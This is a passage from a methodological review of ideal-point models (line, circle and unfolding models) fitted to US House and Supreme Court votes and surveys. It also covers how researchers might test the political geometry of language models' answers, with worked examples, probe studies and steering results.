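The probit unfolding model fits better than the line in every House from 1987 to 2022. It also has a better WAIC than the graded model in all of them except the 101st, 110th, 111th and 112th, where the graded model's WAIC is very slightly better.

One of the peaked curves comes from the January 2019 vote on the House's rules. Three moderate Republicans supported the Democrats' rules, while three Democrats opposed them, including Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, two of the most liberal members. The fitted probability of a yes vote is high for most Democrats and the most centrist Republicans, and lower towards both ends.

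The two unfolding models disagree most about the House of 2001–02. The probit version ranks seven Democrats as clearly more centrist than the graded model does, and six of them belonged to centrist caucuses. It also places several Republicans from a moderate group closer to the centre. These checks favour the probit version, but Lei and Rodriguez chose them after seeing the rankings. They also acknowledge that both models sometimes mistake centrists for extremists, or the reverse.

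None of these studies compares an unfolding model with a circle on the same votes. Lei and Rodriguez have worked on both, but their unfolding papers compare unfolding models only with line models and the graded model. The 2001–02 House allows an indirect comparison. The scores in the logistic paper imply that the probit unfolding model beats the line by about 3,460 points, while Yu and Rodríguez's circle beat the line by 988 on what appears to be the same scale. This suggests that the unfolding model fits better, but differences in how the researchers prepared the votes or calculated the scores could account for some of the gap.

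The Supreme Court shows the difference between the two shapes more clearly. The circular model puts Felix Frankfurter and Robert Jackson in a third camp around 1950. The unfolding model makes them the two most conservative justices in 1949 and 1950, which is closer to most historians' view of Frankfurter. Both models fit those years better than the standard line model, so a better fit alone can't show whether the Court had two ends or three camps.

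The line and the circle give more consistent results for Hugo Black. Shi, Rodriguez and Lei (2025), in *pumBayes*, a guide to software for the unfolding model, report that Black's posterior for 1967 has two peaks. They rule out a sampler failure as the cause and note that the peaks are consistent with the circular model's results. An unfolding model can leave it uncertain which side of the line a justice is on, and a circle can place the same justice near the bottom, where the two ends meet.

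### Agree-disagree answers

Most questionnaires for language models ask how strongly they agree with a statement, so they are closer to opinion surveys than to roll calls. Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, extended the probit model to such answers. With five levels of agreement, an item has nine positions on the line. The answer at one end of the agreement scale has a single position in the middle, and the other four answers each have two, one on either side. The model also estimates which end of the scale belongs in the middle, so the analyst doesn't have to work this out in advance from each statement's wording.

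They applied it to a survey that Duck-Mayr and Montgomery had used, in which 2,621 Americans answered ten questions about immigration. A few of the statements were partisan, such as one that all undocumented immigrants should have to return home. The rest were compromises that people at both ends might reject. One proposed letting undocumented immigrants stay legally only if they met conditions such as learning English and paying a significant fine. A conservative may object to letting them stay, while a left-winger may object to the conditions.

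| Model | WAIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Line model for graded answers | 77,064 |
| Graded unfolding model | 69,431 |
| Ordinal probit unfolding model | 68,591 |

These scores imply that the new model typically gives the answer a person chose a probability of about 27 percent, up from about 23 percent. Guessing among five options would give 20 percent. The improvement is much larger than the circle's in the House, but most of the variation in people's answers remains unexplained. Even the best model matched the rank correlation within its margin of error for only 29 of the 45 pairs of items.

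The line model did worse than its WAIC alone suggests. Its ranking of respondents had no apparent relation to their party identification, and its estimated relation to support for sending immigrants home was weak and in the wrong direction. Because so many items were compromises, the model's main dimension may have measured willingness to compromise rather than left-right position. The same could happen with a questionnaire for language models if many of its statements were compromises.

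The two unfolding models also differ on the conditional legalisation item. The graded model has to estimate about equal disagreement at both ends. The new model estimates that the far left objects much less strongly than the far right, which is more plausible. However, its extra flexibility may sometimes lead it to fit noise. It estimates that around 10 percent of respondents on the far right disagree with sending all undocumented immigrants home, which surprised Lei and Rodriguez.

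Another difficulty is that peaked items show how far a respondent is from the centre but give little information about the direction, which has to come from the partisan items. A symmetric curve centred at zero gives the same probability to respondents at −1 and 1, so the answer can't help to tell them apart. Under the new model, 8.1 percent of respondents have a posterior with more than one peak, often because they expressed no strong view on the clearly partisan statements. Under the graded model, the figure is 61 percent.

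Averaging such a posterior can wrongly put the respondent in the centre, as it can on the circle. Lei and Rodriguez therefore advise against short questionnaires made up mostly of compromise items. The advice matters especially for language models, which often avoid the most partisan questions.

The reanalysis also showed that Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's published code had swapped two of the answer categories, so the corrected results for the graded model differ somewhat from the originals. Researchers who turn language models' replies into levels of agreement could easily make the same mistake.

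### Odd votes as outliers

The votes that unite the two ends may also be occasional exceptions to an ordinary left-right pattern. Seo and colleagues assume this and adjust a line model for individual odd votes. They tested the method on votes simulated from a line model of the 2011–12 House, reversing up to 80 votes for each of four left-wing Democrats chosen as protesters. With 80 reversals, a standard line model placed the four more than 0.6 units too far towards the centre, while the adjusted model's errors stayed within 0.2.

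The simulation contains the kind of exception that the method assumes, so it provides little evidence about why real members vote together. Seo and colleagues chose the 2011–12 House because they considered it free of systematic protest voting. But Yu and Rodríguez found that a circle fits better than a line in an unbroken run of Houses starting with that one.

For 2019–20, the adjustments move the Squad to the left of their party and move Thomas Massie from the 76th to the 99th percentile of conservatism. The circle also moves these members outwards, and an unfolding model does the same for the Squad. Three explanations can therefore produce much the same correction, so a more believable ranking is not evidence for any one of them.

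Lei and Rodriguez ask whether members at the ends follow different principles or just respond to large random shocks. Their logistic version allows for larger shocks than the normal one, and it improved the WAIC by 349 to 1,176 points in the four Houses they tested. The peaked curves had already improved it by about 2,330 to 3,460 points over a line with normal shocks. So large shocks explain some of the odd votes, but the peaked curves appear to matter more. They would have to fit a line with the larger shocks to be sure, because it might achieve part of the same gain without peaks.

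### Bills as points on a map

The distance-based model that Lee, Kim and Jin applied to South Korea offers another explanation. It is also an unfolding model, whether on a line or a plane, because support for a bill peaks at the bill's own position.

Lee and colleagues tested the standard methods on a simulated legislature with two parties, each split into a majority and a minority faction. Half of the 400 bills divided the parties, and each of the others concerned a single faction. NOMINATE and the multidimensional version of the Bayesian line model both classified the votes accurately, but their maps mostly merged the four factions into two party blocks. The distance-based model separated the factions more clearly, and its predictions for the US House of 2023–24 were competitive with those of the standard Bayesian model. Two maps can therefore predict votes about equally well but differ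 in which legislators they show as close together.

### A curved plot without a curved space

Even a perfectly one-dimensional set of answers can produce a horseshoe. Suppose five respondents answer four items, and each respondent says yes to one more item than the last. Principal components analysis, which several studies of language models used, gives them these coordinates.

| Respondent | Answers | First component | Second component |
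|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no, no, no, no | −0.97 | −0.44 |
| 2 | yes, no, no, no | −0.60 | 0.17 |
| 3 | yes, yes, no, no | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 4 | yes, yes, yes, no | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 5 | yes, yes, yes, yes | 0.97 | −0.44 |

The five points form an arch when plotted on a plane. The second component accounts for 18 percent of the variance but contains only the order of the respondents, which the first component already gives. It would therefore be a mistake to name the second component after a political issue.

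The arch appears because this method measures distance as the square root of the number of disagreements. Respondents 1 and 3 disagree on two items, so they are 1.41 apart, and so are respondents 3 and 5. Respondents 1 and 5 disagree on all four items, so they are 2 apart. If all three were on a straight line, respondents 1 and 5 would be 2.83 apart, so the path between them has to bend. An ordinary one-dimensional ideal-point model doesn't need an arch, because its response functions can reproduce all twenty answers from positions on a line.

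Lee and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Diaconis, Goel and Holmes that studied the effect in House votes. The second axis in the Swiss study of language models also came from principal components, so it might partly be an arch of this kind.

Because of this artefact, a curved plot doesn't prove that the space is circular, and the respondents' answers are a better guide. In the example, respondents 1 and 5 sit at the two tips of a horseshoe but disagree on every item. If the ends unite against the middle, the table must contain items on which the two ends give the same answer and the respondents between them give the other. The artefact doesn't explain why the circular model has a better WAIC than the line in some Houses, since that comparison doesn't depend on the shape of a plot.

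## Testing a circle against a line on language models' answers

As of December 2026, no one appears to have fitted a circular ideal-point model to language models' answers. The circular model's successes all come from legislatures and courts, and they may not carry over to language models. A language model answering a questionnaire has none of a politician's strategic reasons for voting no, though it may have learned to write like people who have such reasons.

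### The nearest thing to a circular fit

The closest study concerns values such as prudence and boldness, not politics. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, ran 33 models under 21 prompts each and treated each of the 693 combinations as a respondent. They scored how strongly each respondent's writing supported a long list of values, then reduced the list to five factors using principal component analysis: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. They then fitted Michael Browne's circular model, which places factors close together if they correlate positively and far apart if they correlate negatively.

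Ye and colleagues conclude that the values form a circle, but their evidence is weak. Five factors have only ten correlations among them, and the general form of Browne's model has at least ten unknowns, so it would fit almost any data. They also don't compare the model with a line. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality all correlate positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking, and a line could represent that pattern just as well.

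The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic human values around a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) looks for this circle inside a model. For each value, it compares the internal direction the model uses when it expresses the value unprompted with the one it uses when told to express it. The parts the two directions share fall into Schwartz's broad groups when plotted on two principal components, which account for 72.5 percent of the variance, but the parts that differ show no such circle.

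Both studies put values on a circle, whereas a circular ideal-point model puts respondents on one. These claims are separate because, in an ordinary plane, the items' directions can span the full circle while the respondents are scattered anywhere in the plane.

### Six respondents and two items

An invented example shows what a direct comparison would measure. Six respondents sit on a circle at −150°, −100°, −20°, 20°, 100° and 150°. On a partisan item, the three on the left say yes and the three on the right say no. On a compromise item, only the two at ±20° say yes.

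The log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all the answers, measures the fit. It is zero for perfect prediction and negative otherwise. If the respondents stand on a line in the same order, a steep curve predicts the partisan item almost perfectly, so its log-likelihood approaches 0. For the compromise item, the best a line can do is a flat curve with a one-third chance of a yes for everyone:

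2 ln(1/3) + 4 ln(2/3) = −3.82

On the circle, the yes and no positions are at −90° and 90° for the partisan item, and at 0° and 180° for the compromise item. With precision κ = 1, the circular model assigns these probabilities to the respondents' actual answers.

| Respondents | Partisan item | Compromise item |
|---|---|---|
| ±20° | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| ±100° | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| ±150° | 0.67 | 0.83 |

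The logarithms add up to −1.91 for the partisan item and −1.78 for the compromise item. Moving the partisan outcomes to ±80° would improve the partisan item's sum to −1.79. As κ grows, both items' sums approach zero, because each item's dividing points separate all the yes answers from all the no answers.

| Model | Partisan item | Compromise item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0 | −3.82 | −3.82 |
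| Circle, κ = 1 | −1.91 | −1.78 | −3.69 |
| Circle, κ = 10 | −0.48 | −0.75 | −1.23 |
| Circle, κ = 100 | 0.00 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

At κ = 1 the circle barely beats the line, because it loses on the partisan item most of what it gains on the compromise item. It clearly beats the line only when κ is high, and κ is an extra unknown for each item. If the respondents' positions are given, the line has four unknowns and the circle has six. The Akaike information criterion, a rough standard for such comparisons, subtracts one point for each unknown. The line then scores −7.82 and the circle scores −6 at best.

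Even this lead disappears if the analyst has to estimate the respondents' positions too. The respondent at −20° can then be placed at the far left end of the line, which raises the line's total to −1.91. With six more unknowns in each model, the line scores −11.91 and the circle −12. This placement turns the most moderate left-winger into the most extreme one, but two items aren't enough to show that it is wrong. A proper comparison needs many partisan items to fix the left-right order.

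An unfolding model, whose curve can peak in the middle, also predicts all twelve answers in the example, and so does a plane, so the example doesn't favour a circle over either of them. The unfolding model could also predict a proposal being rejected only by the respondents at ±150°. The circle couldn't, because any half of it that contains both of them also contains someone at 100° or −100°. An unfolding model can match every split that a circle can, as long as the analyst may swap yes and no, because cutting the circle at the bottom and unrolling it turns each half-circle into either one stretch of the line or everything outside one stretch. A circle is therefore preferable to an unfolding model only if it does about as well with fewer unknowns.

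### Why a real test might show nothing

A circle differs from a line only when respondents spread far around the circle, and language models may not spread far enough. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, took 20 choices between pairs of policy proposals from each of 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults. They told open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families each person's age, sex and left-right position, and had the models make the same choices. They then made two two-dimensional maps of the people and proposals, one from the human choices and one from the simulated choices, and used the proposals to align them.

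In the main comparisons, the simulated people's positions had 0.4 to 10.5 percent of the variance of the real people's. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia then refitted the maps from 30 random starting points for each of nine combinations of country and model. The simulated variance was below the human variance in all 270 refits.

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the simulated respondents' standard deviation was about 6 to 32 percent of the human respondents'. If people had a standard deviation of 60° around a political circle, the simulated respondents' would be between 4° and 19°. These angles are only illustrative, because nobody has put these people on a circle. On an arc that short, the line and the circle give practically the same predictions, so we could learn nothing about the shape of the space from a tie between them.

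Part of the compression probably comes from the study's design. The models received only three facts about each person, and with randomness turned off they would give the same answer to the same pair for any two people with the same profile. The answers also come from simulated citizens rather than from different language models answering for themselves. Still, Barmettler's 66 models, which answered without personas, also fell within a small area of Swiss politics.

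An analyst could try to widen the spread with stronger political personas, but that makes the result depend on the prompt. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia told one Qwen model which end of the scale meant extreme left and which meant extreme right, 20.5 to 28.1 percent of its choices changed, depending on the country. In Chile, the correlation between the model's and humans' patterns of which proposals divided left from right rose from −0.44 to 0.41. Yet the Chilean spread shrank further, from 6.2 to 1.6 percent of the human variance, so a clearer left-right pattern doesn't guarantee a wider spread. And if a "far-left" and a "far-right" persona both reject a compromise, that may only reflect how the model's training data describes extremists.

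The test would also be uninformative if too few items divided the respondents, because all the ideal-point models fit about equally well when every respondent gives the same answer. In the example, the circle gains at most 3.82 points from a compromise item. A questionnaire of 60 items adds 60 unknowns to the circle, each with a penalty of one point, so at least 16 items would have to divide the six respondents this way before the circle scored better than the line. More respondents would lower that number, provided they were really distinct.

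Near-copies cause the opposite problem by making a result look decisive when it isn't. If the analyst entered each of the six respondents ten times, the gain from the compromise item would rise from 3.82 to 38.2 points while the number of unknowns per item stayed the same. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, give the same warning about knowledge tests, where related models can violate the independence assumption behind the standard errors.

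### What a sound test would need

The table should contain many people from both ends of the political spectrum, with the language models added afterwards. Language models alone may not vary enough in their positions to show whether the shape is a line or a circle, and Takayama and Shimizu note that estimates of item properties from tens or even hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from a large human sample. A survey that deliberately recruits people from both extremes would be a better source of human data than parliamentary motions. Chen and colleagues already have parties and language models voting on thousands of the same motions, but a parliament has only a handful of parties, and recorded votes don't include reasons.

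The items should include compromises that people could reject from either side, such as "Raise the minimum wage by 5 percent," which is too little for some and too much for others. The items should also include enough ordinary partisan questions to establish which side each respondent is on.

Each compromise needs a reversed version, such as "Reject a 5 percent rise in the minimum wage". A consistent respondent who strongly disagrees with one version should strongly agree with the other, so an ideal-point model should give these two answers the same probability. Lei and Rodriguez point out that the older graded unfolding model can't represent an item that both extremes strongly agree with, so its results depend heavily on the wording.

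Respondents should also explain their answers. Coders who don't know anyone's estimated position would sort the reasons for each "no" answer into "goes too far", "doesn't go far enough" and "something else". If the two ends reject the minimum-wage proposal for opposite reasons, positions estimated from the partisan items should predict which reason a respondent gives. If both ends give the same reason, such as distrust of the government, a second dimension is a better explanation. Language models' reasons need extra care because they can be plausible but have nothing to do with the answers. Asking for the reason before the answer in half the runs would at least show whether the order matters.

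For repeated answers, the analyst can use the share of yes answers, y, directly. Its contribution to the log-likelihood is

y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)

where P is the predicted probability of a yes. Takayama and Shimizu use this approach to combine recorded answers with the probabilities that models assign to answers. It assumes that the two kinds of data measure the same tendency. When they applied it to a well-known knowledge test, the models' estimated abilities shifted systematically between testing methods, so a study of political shape should stick to one.

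The analyst would fit at least four models to the table: a line, a plane, an unfolding model and a circle. Comparing only a line and a circle isn't enough, because the circle could fit better just because some response functions peak in the middle. The analyst would first compare how well the models predict hidden answers, again hiding a whole family's answers to an item together.

Holding out whole respondents is a harder test. The analyst estimates the items' properties without one family of language models, places each member of that family using half of its answers, and predicts the other half. This shows whether the shape works for respondents that weren't used to estimate it. If the circle and the unfolding model both predict better than the line but neither beats the other, the evidence supports peaked response functions but doesn't settle whether the circle is right.

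Finally, the analyst should repeat the whole analysis with different priors, because they can change the results a lot. *Mapping LLM Ideology with Multidimensional IRT* compares three priors for how the items' discriminations on different dimensions relate to one another. The recovered structure correlated with the benchmark at about 56 percent under a flat prior, 40 percent under a standard structured prior, and only 10 percent under a prior that made the discriminations independent. For a circle, the analyst would vary the concentration of the ideal points and the precision κ. If the winning model changes with the prior, the answers don't settle whether a line or a circle fits better.

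### Errors that only a circle makes

A line tends to put confused or evasive respondents in the centre, but a circle can make them look extreme. Suppose a survey has ten partisan items and ten compromises. Yes is the left-wing answer on five of the partisan items and the right-wing answer on the other five. All the items have κ = 1 and the same outcome positions as in the six-respondent example, with yes and no swapped where yes is the right-wing answer. The most likely positions for three respondents, before applying any prior, are as follows.

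| Respondent | On a line | On a circle |
|---|---|---|
| A centrist who accepts every compromise and splits evenly on the partisan items | centre | 0° |
| Says no to everything | centre | 180° |
| Answers at random, splitting evenly on both kinds of item | centre | ±45° or ±135° |

A language model that says no to everything ends up at the very bottom of the circle, beyond both the far left and the far right. Its noes cancel out on the partisan items, but on the compromises they match the most extreme position available. It stays at the bottom even under a von Mises prior with ω = 3, which strongly favours the top. The circle correctly separates this model from a centrist, but it would be a mistake to call the model an extremist. Grok tended to vote no in the Swiss referendums, which suggests that this problem could easily arise.

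A respondent that answers at random fits equally well at four positions on the circle. A circle has no origin, so the circular model has to assign this respondent a political direction even though it has none. A prior centred on zero favours the positions at ±45°, so a language model that answers at random would look moderately left-wing or moderately right-wing with equal probability.

Checking the circular model's fit identifies a respondent that answers at random, but not one that always says no. At 45°, the model gives the random respondent's answers an average probability (geometric mean) of about 0.43, worse than a coin toss. At 180°, it gives the constant no-sayer's answers about 0.71, which looks like a good fit. Reversing the wording of half the compromises solves this, because a respondent that says no to everything then accepts five and rejects five. Its answers look like the random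 respondent's, so checking the fit identifies it too.

Averaging over draws doesn't fix the unstable ranks near ±180°. Suppose the respondent at 150° were at 175° instead, with a posterior standard deviation of 20°. About 60 percent of the draws would make it the most right-wing of the six, and nearly all the rest would fall across the cut and make it the most left-wing. Its average rank would be about fourth, near the middle, although almost no draw would put it there. It is safer to report which anchors a respondent is closest to.

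### What linear probes show about geometry

Researchers can also look for political positions inside a language model with a linear probe. This is a regression that predicts a label, such as a politician's ideology, from the numbers the model computes while it reads a prompt. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) had three small models, including Llama-2-7b, begin a statement by each of 552 American politicians from 2019–21. They then trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the many small components that combine information from different words, to predict the politician's position on the first dimension of DW-NOMINATE.

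Probes on the best attention heads ranked politicians they hadn't been trained on with rank correlations of about 0.85. Without retraining, the same probes also ranked news outlets by slant, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. Adding the probes' directions to the network's activity made its essays more liberal or more conservative. These results are good evidence that the models contain usable left-right information that generalises beyond politicians' names.

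The probes' success is much weaker evidence that the space is a line, because they were given a single number to predict for each politician. Those numbers also come from the Congress in which NOMINATE makes Ocasio-Cortez look fairly moderate, so a perfect probe would reproduce that mistake. The probes' errors might be more informative. If the probes consistently placed her well to the left of her NOMINATE score, the network would contain an ordering closer to the circular model's.

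A linear probe can also work well on a circle, because a circle lies in a plane and a regression can predict either of its coordinates. In the six-respondent example, the horizontal coordinate is −0.34 at −20°, −0.98 at −100° and −0.50 at −150°. A probe for that coordinate would separate left from right perfectly but would still place the respondent at −150° closer to the centre than the one at −100°.

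Kim and colleagues checked linearity in two ways. They first tried non-linear probes, which did slightly better than linear ones on one model and slightly worse on the other two. They also had linear probes predict a scrambled version of the scores that rises and falls about three times between the liberal and conservative ends. The correlation dropped to around 0.5, compared with 0.15 for randomly shuffled scores. This suggests the probes can't predict just any label, but a circle doesn't imply a wave with three peaks.

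A more direct test would take each politician's angle from a circular model of the votes and train one probe on its sine and another on its cosine. The sine roughly measures left versus right. The cosine measures distance from the political centre, which rises and falls once around the circle. If the cosine probe worked much better on politicians it wasn't trained on than a prediction from their left-right scores alone, that would be some evidence of a second coordinate, though positions spread across a plane could also produce this result.

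Other studies of models' internals either assume a line or use labels too coarse to test for a circle. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) learns a separate direction for each of several political dimensions from pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements, so each dimension is a line by design. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) finds left, centre and right texts in roughly that order along one direction, with the centre texts in a band at right angles to it. The paper attributes the band to uncertainty about the midpoint. With only three categories, its plot can't show whether the far left and the far right approach each other.

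Behaviour alone also doesn't settle whether models' political positions lie on a line or a circle. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) predicts from Kim and colleagues' linear account that pushing a model's politics past a certain range should have weaker or even reversed effects. A circle would also predict a reversal, since a respondent that keeps moving left eventually reaches the right. The paper says its results don't identify the mechanism.

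The direction that a probe finds may also change its meaning with the prompt. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, measured where 9,493 common words fall on a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis inside Llama 3.1 8B. With no persona, the correlation between the two was only 0.02. When the model played a liberal, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good", with a correlation of 0.75. When it played a conservative, the relationship reversed and was just as strong. Probes for truth and morality that they had trained without a persona gave politically slanted readings once the model adopted one. They didn't test Kim and colleagues' probes, but if an analyst uses personas to spread out the respondents, one probe may not measure them all on the same scale.

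Finding a real circle inside a network wouldn't settle whether a line or a circle better describes models' political positions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that models represent the days of the week and the months as circles and use them for calendar arithmetic. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) re-examined the weekday circle, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it behaves like seven separate states. When the researchers moved the network's activity steadily around the ring at an early layer, its output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Adding a time of day to a sentence shifted a day's position by at most 6.3°, though neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and tens of thousands of web excerpts left the gaps empty. A ring of political factions could also have nothing meaningful halfway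 between two factions.

Steering offers a more specific test. If political positions form a circle, a model steered further left from the far left would reach the far right without passing through the centre. Kim and colleagues steered in a straight line, and beyond a certain strength the text became incoherent. That doesn't count against a circle, because steering in a straight line would leave the circle. A test would need to steer along the arc and check that the essays stayed coherent and political all the way round.
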